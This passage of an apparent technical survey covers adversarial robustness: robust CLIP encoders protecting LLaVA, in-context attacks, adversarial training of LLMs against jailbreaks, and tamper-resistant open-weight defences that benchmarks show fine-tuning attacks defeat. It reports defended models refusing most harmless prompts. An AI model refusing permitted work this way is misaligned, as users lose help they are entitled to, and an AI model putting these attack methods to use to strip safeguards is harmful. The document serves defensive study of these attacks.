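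The hospital can also run adversarial training during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues found that this mostly fails with an ordinary base model unless fine-tuning updates all the weights. Linear heads stayed below 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, and no method lighter than full fine-tuning exceeded 20% on Caltech256. Starting from CLIP, a much larger ordinary model, didn't help. They concluded that a small robust base model is better than a large non-robust one.

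Ngnawé and colleagues have since weakened that conclusion for full fine-tuning. When training includes strong attacks from the start, the model takes a long time to begin learning the new task. With alterations of up to 4/255, it began to learn Caltech after about 10 epochs (passes through the data), a set of car models after 25, and a set of aircraft after 30, when training was nearly over. They therefore started with unaltered images and gradually increased the size of the attack. With one ordinary base model, this raised accuracy on the aircraft from 7.7% to 73.8%, and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. With a CLIP model on the cars, robust accuracy rose from 1.6% to 74.1%. Across six base models and five datasets, ordinary accuracy improved in all 30 combinations and robust accuracy in 21. Robust accuracy fell slightly or moderately in the other nine, so a hospital that cares only about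 the strongest permitted attack should try both the gradual increase and full-strength attacks from the start.

A hospital that follows this recipe has to do adversarial training itself, which a robust base model was meant to spare it. That training may now be faster. Hua and colleagues' best method starts from a robust base model and trains first a head, then all the weights, against attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) replaced the repeated search for attacks in both stages with a single step. Training took less than a quarter of the time, and robust accuracy fell by only 0.08 points for small attacks and 1.22 for larger ones.

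Liu and colleagues propose putting a filter in front of the unchanged base model. The filter is a small network that compresses each image and rebuilds it, trained so that an altered image compresses to nearly the same vector as the original. They prove that the less an attack can change this vector, the less it can raise the loss on the new task. But this limit also depends on how much a small change in the vector can change the rest of the system's output, which may be a lot if nobody trained the base model to resist attacks.

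### Robust encoders in larger systems

Developers can also make an existing model robust after pretraining. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, connect CLIP's frozen image encoder to a language model, so anyone who fools the encoder can fool both systems.

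Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the image encoder to minimise

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The vector for an altered image has to stay close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered one. This needs no labels, and it took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Because the new vectors resemble the old ones, a downstream party can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else.

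Low loss also implies low sensitivity. If the loss on an image is ℓ, both φ(x + δ) and φ(x) lie within √ℓ of φ₀(x), so they lie within 2√ℓ of each other. Nern and colleagues' theorems show that this limits the damage to any linear head. LLaVA is far more than a linear head, so evidence of its robustness has to come from experiments.

Schlarmann and colleagues altered images by up to 4/255 to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. This worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the robust one. In a second test, they tried to ruin LLaVA's captions, which they scored by similarity to captions written by people. With the original encoder, LLaVA scored 115.5 on unaltered images and 3.1 under attack. With the robust encoder, it scored 102.4 and 40.9. The robust encoder also protected against attack images prepared on a different system.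 OpenFlamingo uses a different language model from LLaVA, but images built to fool it still cut LLaVA's score to 25.5 with the original encoder. With the robust encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on such images.

The fine-tuning reduced accuracy on unaltered images much more for some tasks than for others. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on 13 image-classification datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73.1% to 61.1%. On STL-10, a set of common objects and animals, accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0%, but on the satellite images of EuroSAT it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. The fine-tuning used only ImageNet photographs, which may be why CLIP became less accurate on other kinds of image. A developer that reports only the average would mislead a customer who uses the model to map farmland from satellite images.

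Robustness to attacks doesn't bring robustness to everything else. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult natural images and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases. A robust encoder also doesn't make a system refuse harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts. With the robust encoder, it complied with 13 when there was no attack and 16 under an attack of up to 32/255. With the original encoder, the attack raised the number from 12 to 28.

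Later work has increased the robustness considerably. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image collections and retrained LLaVA's other parts to fit. Under attacks of 4/255, its caption score was 76.6, against 35.1 for Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder in the same test, and its score on unaltered images was only slightly lower (110.4 against 117.3). This favours building in robustness during pretraining over adding a little afterwards, though the downstream party must then retrain the other parts rather than just swap the encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) made CLIP's text encoder robust as well, since an attacker can alter words as easily as pixels.

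A downstream party can lose this robustness without changing the robust encoder's weights. Some systems use two encoders to capture more detail, so Malik and colleagues added the original CLIP alongside their robust encoder. This raised the caption score on unaltered images from 110.4 to 125.9. Under a somewhat weaker attack than before, however, adding CLIP lowered the score from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker only had to fool CLIP.

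## Robustness that carries over through prompting alone

A hospital can also adapt a robust base model by putting labelled scans in the prompt. The linear-head bounds limit how much an attack can raise the loss, but a model can meet such a limit and still perform badly. For one family of tasks, a stronger theorem shows that with enough ordinary examples in the prompt, the model's error under attack approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve.

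In this setting, the prompt contains N unaltered, labeled inputs (the demonstrations) followed by one new input (the query), which an attacker may have altered. The hospital does no training and needs no altered scans of its own.

### A single attention layer

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which uses the raw relevance scores instead of converting them into shares that add up to 1. Their inputs contain a few strong features, which are large and hard to tamper with unnoticed, and many weak ones. The strong feature is in a different place in each pretraining task, so a robust model has to use the demonstrations to find it.

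The best weights can be derived exactly. After standard pretraining, the model adds up all the features with equal weight, whereas adversarial pretraining makes it weight each feature roughly by how strongly that feature agrees with the labels in the demonstrations.

Suppose an input has one strong feature of size 20 and n weak ones of size 1, and an attacker can shift each feature by 2. If every weight is 1, the score is 20 + n and the attack can remove 2(n + 1), so the attacker wins once there are 18 weak features. If each feature's weight equals its size, the score is 400 + n and the attack can remove 40 + 2n, so the attacker doesn't win until there are 360.

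On pairs of handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 94% to 93%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34%, which is still poor, because always giving the same answer would score 50%.

The theory also has two gaps. First, it bounds the average score under attack, which can be positive even when most predictions are wrong, as when a tool scores 10 on one scan and −1 on two others. Second, a single layer is too limited. With enough weak features, even a small attack makes all-zero weights its best option, although a classifier that relied only on the largest feature would still work.

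### A family of rotated tasks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, which Kumano published in October 2026, closes both gaps by using more layers and bounding the error rate itself. Each input has the form

x = y U a

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. U is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, drawn at random for each task. Each task therefore has two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds have the same shape in every task but point in a new direction, which the model must infer from the demonstrations. The attacker may move the query by up to a distance R, which must be less than the length of μ because otherwise the attacker could cancel the average difference between the classes.

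The best possible classifier under attack gives the entries of a the weights

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

and turns them to match the task. The number τ depends on the attack and solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = R. If Σ is diagonal, entry i gets the weight μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ), where σᵢ² is its variance. Without an attack, τ is zero, and entries with little noise get very large weights. An attack has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of variance τ in every entry, so the quiet entries lose most of their advantage.

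### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's scanner reduces each scan to two numbers. For urgent patients, the first averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For other patients, the averages are −1 and −0.2. So μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The attacker can move a scan by a distance of 0.3.

The standard rule, Σ⁻¹μ, has weights of 1 and 20. Its error rates follow in four steps:

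1. An urgent patient's score averages 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24.
2. Without an attack, the rule is wrong when the score falls below zero, which happens for 1.3% of patients.
3. An attack can lower the score by at most 0.3 times the length of the weight vector, which is 0.3 × 20.02 = 6.0.
4. The average score under attack is then −1.0, so 67% of patients get the wrong verdict.

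For the robust rule, τ is about 0.30, so the weights are 1/1.30 = 0.77 and 0.2/0.31 = 0.65. The table also includes a rule that ignores the second number.

| Rule | Weights | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 20 | 1.3% | 67% |
| Robust | 0.77 and 0.65 | 12% | 22% |
| First number only | 1 and 0 | 16% | 24% |

The trade-off comes from the second number. It is the better clue on ordinary scans, because its average is two standard deviations from zero while the first number's is only one, and the standard rule relies on it almost entirely. But the attacker can move it by 0.3, more than its average of 0.2, and so reverse what it indicates.

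The robust rule is also the ordinary best rule for scans that somebody has already attacked. The worst attack on it lowers the two averages to 0.77 and 0.0065. Dividing these by the variances, 1 and 0.01, gives weights of 0.77 and 0.65 again.

If both numbers were equally noisy, adding τ would shrink both weights in the same proportion and leave every prediction unchanged, so robustness would not reduce accuracy. Kumano proves that whenever the noise levels differ among the entries that carry information, adversarial pretraining lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount that more data cannot recover. A hospital that never faces an attacker loses this accuracy too, because the developer chose the size of the attack during pretraining.

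### Depth, tasks and demonstrations

The theorem requires at least r layers. When Σ is diagonal, r is the number of different noise levels among the entries with a nonzero mean, so it is 2 in the example. The first layer can average the demonstrations, each multiplied by its label, which gives μ turned to match the task. Each further layer can multiply by Σ once more, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σᴸ⁻¹μ. The robust weights in the example are about 3.28μ − 2.51Σμ, so they need two layers.

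This depth is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example, a single layer with μ as its weights would get 23% of attacked scans wrong, compared with 22% for the robust rule.

With enough layers, some fixed set of weights has an error under attack that exceeds the best possible by an amount proportional to 1/N, for every task in the family. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the bound on the excess. A second theorem covers weights found by adversarial pretraining on T tasks, where the excess is at most proportional to

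1/√T + 1/N

The constants are unspecified, so a developer can't use these rates to calculate how many tasks or demonstrations it needs. The result also assumes that training finds the best weights within a size limit. The proof for gradient-based training covers only a two-layer model in which training changes one matrix.

If r is at least 2, standard pretraining doesn't reach the best robust error even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. In the example, a perfectly trained standard model would learn the weights 1 and 20, and its error rate under attack would be 45 percentage points higher than the robust rule's.

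In an experiment with artificial data and ten noise levels, more demonstrations seemed to make the standard model less robust. Increasing the number from 10 to 1,000 in both pretraining and testing raised its ordinary accuracy from 84.6% to 98.4% but lowered its robust accuracy from 63.5% to 45.1%. The example suggests that this happens because a model with more demonstrations can better identify the quiet entries that an attacker exploits. With the same increase, the adversarially pretrained model's robust accuracy rose from 67.8% to 77.6%. The robust figures varied widely between runs.

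Robustness can also require longer prompts. If the inputs have d entries and the attack can cancel nearly all of the average difference between the classes, the model needs a number of demonstrations proportional to √d to come within a fixed margin of the best robust error, but only one to come equally close to the best ordinary error.

### How far the theorem reaches

The unseen tasks differ from the pretraining tasks only in direction and share the same μ and Σ. Pretraining can therefore build the right combination of μ and Σμ into the weights, but that combination may be wrong for data with a different μ or Σ. Suppose a hospital's older scanner doubles the standard deviation of the first number, raising its variance to 4. The simplest two-layer model that computes the robust rule would then give that number a weight of 3.28 − 2.51 × 4, or about −6.8. The negative weight would turn evidence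 of urgency into evidence against it, and the model would misclassify 69% of unaltered scans. Another trained model might fail less badly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related model, which tolerated a change in the inputs' mean but was sensitive to a change in their covariance.

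The theorem also assumes that the attacker can alter only the query. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) that an attacker who can replace one demonstration can make an ordinary single-layer linear transformer give any answer. Their model predicts a number, roughly by multiplying each demonstration's label by its similarity to the query and averaging the results. If there are 40 demonstrations and one has a similarity of 2, raising its label by 60 raises the prediction by 60 × 2/40 = 3. The model cannot discard an absurd label. Kumano's model also averages its demonstrations, so the same attack would probably work on it.

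Transformers built like GPT-2 were vulnerable too, but adversarial training against attacks on three demonstrations gave considerable protection against attacks on seven. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, studied how even factually correct demonstrations can disrupt a prediction. A hospital that writes its own prompt can check the demonstrations, but software that picks them automatically from past patients' scans may let an attacker supply some of them.

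Finally, the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital fine-tunes the model. During training, the developer accounted for the temporary weight change that the demonstrations imitate, but not for a permanent one.

### Ordinary transformers on photographs

Linear attention is a simplification, so Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention. In each task, the model used 50 demonstrations of each of two classes of photograph to tell the classes apart. None of the test classes appeared in pretraining. The attacker altered a 512-number summary of each photograph rather than its pixels. The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

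| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% / 27.6% | 78.0% / 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% / 52.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

The Caltech result is encouraging because robust accuracy rose by 38.6 points while ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4. On Tiny ImageNet, the robust model did barely better under attack than a tool that always gives the same answer. In both cases the new classes came from the same photograph collection as the old ones, a much smaller change than going from holiday snapshots to chest scans. Nobody has yet tested the idea at the scale of a modern base model.

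### Language models and unseen kinds of request

Adversarial training of language models usually aims to make them refuse harmful requests. An attacker rewrites a harmful request until the model complies, and the model is then trained to refuse the rewritten versions too. No theorem like Kumano's covers this case, because nobody can describe all harmful requests as rotations of one another.

An adversarially trained model may refuse a request with an elaborate computer-generated attack attached, yet comply when somebody translates the request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to training sets that cover too few ways of asking. To broaden the coverage, they start from a harmful answer and use a second language model to generate a thousand requests that could lead to it.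 They keep the 16 most effective requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours, then train the target model on these while also perturbing the vectors that represent the words.

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) have the attacked model write its answer, and a frozen copy that sees the original request corrects that answer word by word. The model can thus learn to refuse even after it has begun to comply. They trained on 100 harmful behaviours and tested on 100 different ones. The table shows the share of test behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded, and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

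| Model | Defence | Broken by some attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hu and colleagues | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 14% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hu and colleagues | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 8% | 44% |

This is good evidence that refusal carries over to new harmful subjects, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new methods of attack, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained against the same methods they tested. *CHASE* (2026) instead trains the defender against a second model that learns to invent attacks, and reports broader protection across attack methods than training on fixed templates gives.

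Both defences make the model refuse many harmless requests. The Qwen model that Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained refused 68% of harmless prompts containing a word that also has a violent meaning. It called stopping a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it. The model in *CHASE* refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Attackers often use fictional framings, so the model learned to treat the framing itself as a sign of an attack.

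In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used no harmful requests in training. They trained models to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as one about choosing words with care, while perturbing the models' internal activations. In Llama 3, the average failure rate on unseen collections of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Llama 2 improved much less. Under one standard attack, its failure rate fell only from 40% to 34% in the version tuned to stay useful. The Llama 3 model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. A model that refuses almost everything that looks dangerous will also refuse most new harmful requests, so a developer can't judge such a defence by its failure rate alone.

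## Making harmful fine-tuning expensive

A developer that releases open weights can't stop anyone from fine-tuning them. But it can try to make a forbidden task as hard to teach the released model as an untrained one, while keeping permitted tasks easy to teach. Henderson and colleagues call such a model self-destructing, and built a small one in 2022.

### Blocking one task

To measure how much a base model helps an attacker, they compare two searches. Both fine-tune on the same n examples and try the same number of training settings, but one starts from the released weights and the other from random weights:

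help(n) = best score from released weights − best score from random weights

Suppose an attacker with 50 examples reaches 80% accuracy starting from the released weights and 60% starting from random ones. The released weights then give the attacker a 20-point advantage, which the developer wants to reduce to zero or less. A second measure compares the computing power needed to reach a given score, but the experiments tested only the data-based measure.

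The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, uses two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden task for several steps, like an attacker. It also learns a head and a learning rate that make this simulated attack stronger.
2. It measures the copy's loss on the forbidden task after each step.
3. In the outer loop, it changes the original weights to raise those losses and to lower the loss on a permitted task.
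4. It starts again with a new copy.

The permitted task keeps step 3 from ruining the whole network. Step 3 could also fail by teaching the model to give the opposite of every correct answer. The loss would then be very high, but an attacker could recover the correct answers by reversing the model's. The program therefore adjusts the simulated attacker's answers in the attacker's favour, reversing them if that helps, before it measures the loss.

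Henderson and colleagues tested the method on professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. With the original pronouns, even a random network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so the researchers replaced every pronoun with a form of "they". They used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and gave the attacker 50 attempts to find good training settings.

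The attacker did about as badly with the self-destructing model as with a random network at every amount of data tested. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to produce this result, although the real attacker could take up to 1,000. The researchers also tried an adversary like those used for fair representations, which removes traces of gender without simulating any fine-tuning. It made no apparent difference to the attacker's results, so hiding information from a head gave no protection against fine-tuning.

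The blocked model learned professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but it had already trained on that task. The experiment didn't test whether the model could still learn permitted tasks it had never seen, which matters most for a general-purpose model. The developer also has to know the forbidden task in advance and collect data for it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, solves

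min over θ of λ₁ E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_retain measures how badly the model predicts harmless text and how far its internal vectors have moved from their earlier values. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

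This resembles adversarial training on images, with the attacker altering weights instead of pixels. But adversarial training searches for the worst alteration of each image, while TAR averages over a sample of attacks, so a low average doesn't rule out a successful attack outside the sample.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as scrambling the model's representation of dangerous text, and then trains the model to keep that safeguard under fine-tuning attacks. For dangerous knowledge, this second stage took 750 outer steps, with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. Computing exactly how each released weight affects the result of 64 further steps may be infeasible, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the released ones. For example, if an attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and the gradient of L_safe at 1.4 is 2, then with a step size of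 0.1, TAR lowers the released weight from 1.0 to 0.8.

The choice of L_safe was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had, the model learned to raise the loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps. They then rewarded the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next words. This eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

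They tested the result with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The last two columns show accuracy on questions about other subjects.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
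| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best of four other defences ended at 61.3%, 44.3% and 41.3%, so TAR was clearly more resistant in this test. But it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, and it was less reliable against some attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

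TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score had also fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

### Scrambling harmful representations and linking harm to damage

Other defences change the model an attacker starts from, without simulating an attack to check where further training leads. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the model to make its vectors for harmful questions and answers look like random noise in every layer, to leave an attacker nothing to build on. Representation rerouting puts the vectors for harmful inputs at right angles to the original ones. In Tamirisa and colleagues' test of refusals, the model with RepNoise complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after the attacks and the model with rerouting complied with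 84.8%, no better than the ordinary model. The RepNoise figure comes from an older Llama model, so it isn't strictly comparable.

SEAM, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compare with TAR, lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it damage the whole model. It trains the model to reduce

cos(g_harm, g_good)

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_good is the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A cosine of −1 means that the two gradients point in opposite directions.

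Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the harmful loss, g_harm, is (1, 0), while the gradient of the loss on ordinary text, g_good, is (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between them is −0.8. An attacker's training step of size 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.08. If g_good were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would lower both losses.

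An attacker who keeps fine-tuning would end up with a model that complies with requests but performs badly at everything. But the calculation covers only a small step from the released weights, and the gradients can change direction as the weights move. SEAM also can't distinguish an attacker from a customer whose legitimate training data resemble the harmful examples.

### Why curvature controls the speed of training

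These methods came without a theory of why they should work. Rosati and colleagues supplied one by asking what determines the number of training steps. They considered three ways for a defender to increase it:

- The defender could trap the attacker at a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Such traps seem to be rare in deep networks, are hard to find, and don't hold against some common training methods.
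- The defender could move the weights further from any that perform the harmful task. But a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to push it away have failed.
- The defender could increase the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

They chose curvature. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, a and b:

loss = ½(10,000a² + b²)

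The curvature is 10,000 along a and 1 along b. A training step of size η multiplies a by 1 − 10,000η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.0002, a swings further from zero at every step and the loss grows without bound. With a step size of 0.0001, a no longer diverges, but b shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so it takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a step size of 0.5 would halve b in one step.

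Better training methods reduce the slowdown but do not remove it. On a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough for the fastest gradient-only method grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so multiplying the curvature by 10,000 multiplies that number by about 100.

A developer can raise the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. For example, a model that computes uvx with u = v = 1 gives the same outputs if the developer changes u to 100 and v to 0.01, because the product uv is still 1. But a small change in v now changes the output 100 times as much. If the loss is half the squared error and x = 1, the curvature along v rises from 1 to 10,000.

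Rosati and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks. The largest curvature is at least as large as the strongest stretch that a weight matrix applies to its inputs, times factors that depend on the other layers. Their defence, SpecDef, greatly increases this stretch in a few matrices and compensates elsewhere in the network. An attacker must then either take steps too small for training to have a useful effect or take larger steps that break the model.

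Applying the defence to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. Multiplying the stretch by as much as a billion changed scores on standard benchmarks by no more than a point. With a large enough multiplier, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate tested, and training methods that account for curvature did no better.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A hospital could still prompt the protected model but couldn't fine-tune it on triage notes. SpecDef therefore doesn't meet the definition of binding when a permitted task needs fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data.

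### A limit on slowing training

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can restore fast training by using a larger model. According to a proof by Rosati and colleagues, the size of that model needs to grow only roughly with the logarithm of the factor by which the developer multiplies the stretch. The developer can multiply by a million as easily as by a thousand, but doing so only about doubles the model size the attacker needs.

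The increase was steeper in a test that altered every layer of a small model, because the layers' effects compounded. Multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million forced the attacker to use about 4, 6 and 10 times as many weights. Even so, the enlarged model took 7.5 seconds per training step instead of 2.7, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

The limit applies beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about the network, Rosati and colleagues prove that altering the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound while preserving the outputs. They conclude that no defence that works only by slowing training can guarantee security. This doesn't rule out other kinds of defence, or mean that the slowdown is always negligible.

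### Independent tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of defences and models, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. A separate model then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

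An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search can produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help anyone. One model's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized for harmfulness alone.

On all 21 models, the most effective attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Of these defences, TAR did best, lowering the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the capability test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

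Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's inventors recommended. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences left the Llama models barely able to answer the capability test and still mostly failed to keep them safe. In smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, attacks worked about as well as on the 8-billion versions, so size alone didn't seem to help.

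The benchmark tests whether models refuse, not whether they lack dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't contradict TAR's better results on weapons questions. It also reports the best attack among 40 attempts rather than the effort needed to find it. A defence that made attackers try 30 settings instead of one could get the same worst-case score as no defence.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) did test knowledge, fine-tuning eleven models for 500 steps and checking them every 100. Each model's score is its safety (the share of dangerous biology questions it gets wrong) multiplied by its capability (its accuracy on ordinary questions). A model with 0.6 on both scores 0.36, while one with 0.9 on one and 0.15 on the other scores 0.135. TAR came last with 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

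TAR's high average safety score in this test, 0.917, means that the model got only about 8% of the dangerous questions right, when guessing among four options would get 25%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was also below 25%, at 14.4%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers to any kind of question. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences between models mean little, but this one is large.

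### Why results depend on the settings

Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while in independent tests the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples at 32 per step is only about 310 steps. But units don't explain the gap for TAR. An early version of its paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, and a later version claims hundreds.

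Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why such claims fail in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the original test of RepNoise with the same released model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples. The reported result was within the range they found over five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Rerunning attacks on TAR with different random seeds also sometimes defeated it. Other small changes, such as using a different program for the same training or slightly rewording the test prompt, could change the results considerably.

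An attacker needs only one successful fine-tuning run. If a defence withstands 80% of runs, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of withstanding five independent ones. A paper that tests a single run will therefore usually report that the defence held, even though an attacker who tries five times will usually break it.

Averages can be misleading in the same way. An average score of 35% over 26 attacks could mean that every attack left the model at about 35%, or that 22 left it at 29% and four restored it to 70%.

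A defence that changes the curvature of the loss also changes which learning rates work, so an evaluator who tries only one rate may wrongly conclude that the model can't learn the harmful task. When Rosati and colleagues tested earlier defences, they fine-tuned a TAR model at five learning rates. At one rate, the model still answered only 31% of dangerous biology questions correctly after 510 steps, but at each of the other four it passed 60% within about 130 steps.

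Defences that simulate attacks are especially sensitive to the attack settings because the developer has optimised the model against a particular set of them. TAR's 64-step simulations give direct evidence about attacks of that kind, but resistance to longer or different attacks has to be tested. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the best attack settings separately for each model.

### Whether a higher cost is worth having

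Defenders can argue that these tests set the wrong standard. Qi and colleagues, who broke two defences, accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. Like Rosati and colleagues, they distinguish security against motivated attackers from safety against accidents.

The evidence is better for the safety case, in which a customer loses refusals through harmless fine-tuning and isn't searching for settings that defeat a defence. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack that resembles fine-tuning on a poorly cleaned dataset, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. The same tuned defences did almost nothing against the full-strength attack,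 which still produced scores of at least 0.82.

Defences can also make a malicious attacker train for longer. At the four learning rates where TAR failed in Rosati and colleagues' test, the protected model needed three to seven times as many steps as the undefended one to reach a score of 60%, partly because it started from a lower score. But the undefended model needed only 10 to 30 steps, so the increase was small in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

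Sharing weakens the deterrent further, because once somebody has removed a safeguard and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The work required of each attacker would matter more if each one wanted the model for a different task and had to gather separate data for it, as Henderson and colleagues imagined. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle gathering the data would be. It could be a larger obstacle if the developer had also kept the dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

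Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe defences the way manufacturers describe safes. One standard rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model's developer could similarly state the number of training steps, the kinds of data and the range of settings that its safeguard withstood. It could also report how many runs it tested and how much the safeguard reduced the model's capabilities.

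## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

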